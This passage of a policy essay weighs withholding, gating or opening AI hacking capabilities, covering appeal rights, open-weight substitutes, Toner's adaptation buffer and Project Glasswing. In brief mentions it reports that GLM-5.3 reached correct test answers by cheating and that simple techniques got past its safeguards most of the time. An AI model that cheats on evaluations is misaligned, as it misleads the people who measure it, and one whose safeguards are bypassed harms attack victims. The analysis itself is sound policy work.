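The AI programmes offer much less recourse than British banking or US credit reporting. British banks must now give 90 days' notice before closing an account and explain why in writing, with exceptions for suspected crime. The rule covers accounts opened since April 28, 2026, and customers can complain to a free ombudsman. In the US, a credit bureau must usually investigate a disputed entry within 30 days.

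| Decision | Is there a right to a reason? | Time limit | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI refuses a gun sale | Yes, on request | 60 days to answer a challenge | Court |
| US credit bureau reports wrong data | Right to see the file | Usually 30 days to investigate | Court |
| British bank closes a newer account | Yes, with exceptions | 90 days' notice | Ombudsman or court |
| Anthropic refuses cybersecurity access | None in the programme's rules | Targets of two days or two weeks; none for the top tier | None in the programme's rules |
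| OpenAI refuses Daybreak access | No | None published | None in the programme's rules |

OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Applicants can try again only if the system offers another attempt. However, if a member loses access because of a security setting or a change of plan, OpenAI states in the notice which requirement the account no longer meets. Members can also ask support to look into a clearly defensive request that was blocked.

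Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after a week, but those who don't know what was missing may send the same evidence and be rejected again.

People in the EU may have stronger rights. If a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, data protection law lets them contest it and demand that a human review it. Losing access to an AI model might count as such an effect for someone whose livelihood depends on it, but no court has settled the question.

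NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, which sets standards for identity services that US federal agencies use, shows what recourse AI companies could offer. Services must give applicants an easy-to-find way to resolve failures and delays, and must assess whether it works. NIST also encourages them to provide "trusted referees", trained staff who can verify people who can't get through the normal process, such as those without the usual documents. Face matching must not be more than 25 percent less accurate for any demographic group than it is overall. The product in the government study that rejected too many Black participants had an error rate for them at least 35 percent above its average, though that figure covers the whole process, not just the face match.

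A detailed explanation can also help an impostor. If a company reveals that a date of birth didn't match its records, a thief can try another. NIST requires services to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their claims were accurate. But a company can safely tell an applicant that a photograph was blurred or that a certificate had expired. When it can't reveal the reason, it could let someone outside the original team review the evidence.

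In the worked example, if half of the 10,000 honest people whom the gate refused won an appeal, together they would gain $5 million a year. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 2,600 hours at 15.6 minutes each, the average for a human check in the study of DNA customers, and would cost much less than $5 million.

The greater risk is that attackers will appeal too. The gate in the example refuses 85 or 86 of them. If a tenth of those won their appeals, the number of attackers with access would almost double. Appeals would then do more good than harm only if each attacker caused less than about $585,000 of damage. If each caused $2 million, appeals would do more good than harm only if reviewers admitted no more than about 3 percent of the refused attackers. Appeals are therefore most useful for correcting specific mistakes, such as a misread passport or a match with the wrong person's record. They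 are more dangerous when the reviewer gives a plausible applicant the benefit of the doubt.

The FBI overturned 28 percent of the gun denials that people challenged in 2023, so an appeals process can reveal many errors. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish similar figures without describing how their checks work.

### Whether refusing everyone is fairer

Withholding avoids most of these problems. Nobody has to show a passport or find a sponsor, and a famous university gets the same answer as a self-taught programmer in Argentina. A company that denies a capability to everyone can't favour its friends. People who value equal treatment for its own sake therefore have a reason to prefer withholding, even if gating would produce more total benefit.

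Philosophers call the usual reply the levelling-down objection, a name associated with Derek Parfit. If equality is always valuable in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in at least one respect, although it would help nobody. Denying 90,000 people a research tool they could use safely, because a check would wrongly exclude another 10,000, looks similar, since the 10,000 don't get the tool either way. Wybitul makes the practical argument that if a company requires verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users either gain access or remain without it.

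This argument doesn't apply when a gate replaces open access, because the people who fail the check lose something they had. The company then needs to show that the gate prevents enough harm to justify their loss. Once a company has built a verification system, it can also more easily put other capabilities behind it, including some that it would once have left open.

Screening can leave the people it excludes worse off than if the capability were withheld from everyone. A self-employed penetration tester, for example, can win clients from large firms through skill when nobody has the best model. If only the large firms have it, they can finish the same job in a day, and the tester may lose the business altogether. Some people without access benefit, though, as Chrome's users did when OpenAI's restricted model found flaws in the browser.

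Gating may also weaken the pressure to correct mistakes. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the most demanding customers leave a failing organisation, it loses the people most likely to complain. A gate could have a similar effect by satisfying well-connected users first. Prominent critics objected to Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research, and the company changed them within two days. If it had exempted major laboratories and universities from the start, fewer influential people would have had reason to object on behalf of everyone else.

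Withholding a capability from everyone is also less equal than it appears, because specialists lose the most and the developer's own staff can often still use the model. Someone who cares about equality could therefore reasonably accept screening, as long as it gives people without an institutional affiliation a realistic way to get access.

A company can also share some of the benefit with people it doesn't admit. If the security products that run Mythos 5 in the background were free for small open-source projects, a programmer without certificates could still get their code repaired. That wouldn't help an independent tester whose job is to write exploits, but it would reduce the loss for many of the others who are shut out.

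## How long a restriction works when others can supply the capability

A penetration tester or a criminal whom Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight Chinese model instead. Withholding a capability and screening its users both become less effective as such substitutes appear. Earlier controls on encryption weakened when foreign products improved, and controls on methamphetamine weakened when Mexican producers replaced small American laboratories.

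For an attacker, another company's closed model is an imperfect substitute for a restricted one, because that company can also refuse requests and ban users. Nobody can do either with an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Suppose each attacker in the earlier example would do $12 million of harm, enough to make withholding the best policy. Once about 21 percent of refused attackers can find an equal substitute, refusing an attacker prevents less than $9.5 million of harm on average, and gating becomes better than withholding. Opening becomes better only when about 99 percent of refused attackers can find one.

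Those figures assume that honest users can't switch. If they switch as readily as attackers, the value of access falls as fast as the harm. The ranking of the three policies then stays the same as long as the check is free. If the check costs $100, gating can't be the best policy once access is worth less than $125 a year. In hacking, attackers probably switch more readily than honest users. A hospital may have rules against Chinese software, and a criminal may prefer a model that leaves no records with an American company.

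### The gap between closed and open-weight models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a US ban on publishing weights would not have lengthened the overall gap. Washington debated such a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

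The research group Epoch AI uses a different index, and Barry applies a version of it to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI runs its own hacking tests, including simulated attacks on company networks. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 almost five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

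| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
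| AISI | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | About 5 months |

AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025. The gap has narrowed since then, though AISI thinks it has stayed roughly the same since July.

A model's general score is a poor guide to its hacking ability. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. But NIST reports that in 41 attempts it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models averaged 20 such exploits. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, lagged less in hacking than it did overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched a closed model four months older in hacking and one six months older overall.

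The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training on Fable's outputs. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about subjects such as general knowledge and programming. If so, a classifier that blocks hacking answers also keeps them out of rivals' training data, which delays the rival hacking models that would make the classifier pointless.

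Public benchmark scores may also understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. In one set of tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

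Biology seems to have no comparable published estimate, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. A developer that wants to know how long a biology restriction will work therefore has to test the open-weight models itself.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner argues against trying to stop the spread of dangerous AI because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly. A government can keep track of the few organisations able to build the most advanced model, because training one costs more every year, but someone worried about misuse cares about the fixed level. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives some idea of the speed. In 2025 the group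 found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Utilities can rework their security, governments can stockpile protective equipment, and DNA companies can start screening. Restricting access lengthens the buffer. Forecasting a dangerous capability earlier also lengthens it, without denying anyone access.

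Toner was arguing against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep misusable models away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards. Toner accepts that each measure might help for a while, but thinks enforcing them indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and still fail. Toner also concedes that the buffer could be too short, for instance if someone found a way to make existing models much better at hacking. With a gap of about five months, that concern looks serious. A software company can fix a flaw in that time, but a hospital can't replace all its old equipment, and a new vaccine usually takes much longer.

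One reply is that even a short delay is valuable. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate of the added harm from cybercrime is $67.9 billion a year. At that rate, a five-month delay would prevent about $28 billion of harm, or about $13 billion if AI helped defenders offset most of the harm from common crimes. Both figures depend on the restriction working almost perfectly and on attackers having no substitute in the meantime. Toner agrees that delay is worthwhile, so the disagreement is mainly about how long to keep trying to restrict the capability and how much to burden everyone else in doing so.

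Another reply is that most would-be attackers couldn't use a powerful open-weight model well. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that downloading the weights doesn't supply the computing power and tools that make a model effective, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. This is a good point about the largest operations, but smaller ones are cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to run teams of hacking agents on private machines, where no company would see them.

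So far, there is no public evidence that the worst predictions have come true. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published that model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is only weak reassurance, because a month is a short time and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Lack of skill is a bigger obstacle in biology, where an attacker also has to do laboratory work.

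Open-weight developers could also lengthen the buffer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This has achieved little in hacking, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 even though Moonshot had filtered out cyberattack material. Filtering looks more promising in biology. But every leading open-weight developer would have to do it, and Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

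Some people think open release helps defenders enough to make up for the risk. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that GLM-5.2 helped his company defend itself during a breach, and that the same kind of system could stop millions of attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Henry Papadatos, head of the research group SaferAI, who calls this overstated, saying that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

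### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models shows how a company can use the time before others can supply the same capability. On April 7, 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reports that the company did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but wanted to offer other Mythos-class models widely once it had new safeguards.

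By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than on finding them.

Flaws in open-source software were fixed slowly. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports 6,202 suspected high or critical flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 as real, and 1,094 of those as high or critical. One flaw would have let an attacker forge digital certificates and impersonate a trusted service. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers had received details of 1,596 flaws by early June and fixed 97, or 6 percent.

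These are early figures, and researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders need to check its claims. He called the project a fantastic public relations move and said Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

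Even a finished patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model identified the flaw each fix repaired and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore put users at risk until they receive the update.

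Access widened over the summer. By early July more than 100 American organisations had Mythos 5 and the public had Fable 5. On August 21 Anthropic began offering its enterprise customers security scans by Mythos 5. From October 6, six months after the first partners got access, verified organisations and individuals outside Glasswing could apply to use a Mythos model directly.

An attacker could download GLM-5.3, a rough equivalent of Mythos Preview, about five weeks before an independent defender could apply for Mythos. Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested it, then published them. In one test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, says that models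 comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In the Anthropic paper's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

This partly supports the complaint that early access favoured large firms. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while doing little about the weaknesses that make attacks so damaging.

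Starting with large firms made sense because their fixes also protect people who never used Mythos. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, and in August it added a $35 million fund of Claude credits. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but they don't pay volunteers to review them, and by June there was a backlog of flaws to review and fix.

### When to loosen a restriction

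A developer could decide in advance what would make it move a capability from withheld to gated, and from gated to open. Based on the earlier calculation, it could measure three things.

How long a restriction works depends partly on whether attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Only models that they can use without passing a check should count. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who considered the two equal on a range of hacking benchmarks. But OpenAI could still block requests and ban users. If each company dropped its restrictions because the other offered a similar restricted model, attackers would soon be able to use both.

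The second is how many people have installed defences, which is a better measure than how many flaws researchers have found. Substitutes and defences both reduce the harm that a restriction prevents, and their effects multiply. In the example with $12 million of harm per attacker, if 90 percent of attackers had an equal substitute and defences stopped 90 percent of the remaining harm, the restriction would prevent only $120,000 of harm per attacker, which is almost exactly the point at which opening becomes the best policy.

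The third is how well the classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful, is a poor measure when attackers are rare. A developer should measure how often the classifier misses harmful requests and how often it flags harmless ones, using a fixed set of test requests, and have outsiders repeat the test. If the classifier can identify a small set of dangerous requests, the developer can allow all the others without waiting for substitutes or defences.

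| Measure | Withheld to gated | Gated to open |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent models | Forecasts put an open-weight equivalent within about six months | An open-weight model without safeguards does as well on private tests |
| Defences | Makers of the most exposed software have had a head start | Most users have installed fixes for the serious flaws found |
| Classifier and checks | Outsiders have tested the user check and the monitoring | Both error rates are public, and any remaining block is narrow |

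The six months in the table are calculated backwards from the arrival of an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, which took less than five months. If a maintainer needs three months to confirm a flaw, fix it and distribute the fix, independent defenders should have had access by the second month. Anthropic had reasons to wait, since its safeguards weren't ready and the June export order interrupted its plans. But a developer that starts building its verification system only after it has a dangerous model will probably finish too late.

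Anthropic could restore a block on its own service within hours if attacks increased, so it can open access on weaker evidence than a developer needs before publishing a model's weights.

Few developers have committed to anything this specific. Anthropic said in April that wider release depended on new safeguards and set out the next stages in August, but it gave no error rate or patching target that would trigger them. Z.ai did set a date for GLM-5.3, though *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the model's temporary guardrails with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require. A date is easy to verify, but two weeks is far too short for most users to receive fixes.

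OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has changed and to announce any adjustment. This comes closest to a trigger based on equivalent models, but it allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards without requiring it to, and sets no numerical threshold. In June 2026 the company made its restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The US government hasn't set such a requirement either. It reviews some closed models for hacking risk under a voluntary framework, but the framework reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight models, whose release would set off the first trigger.
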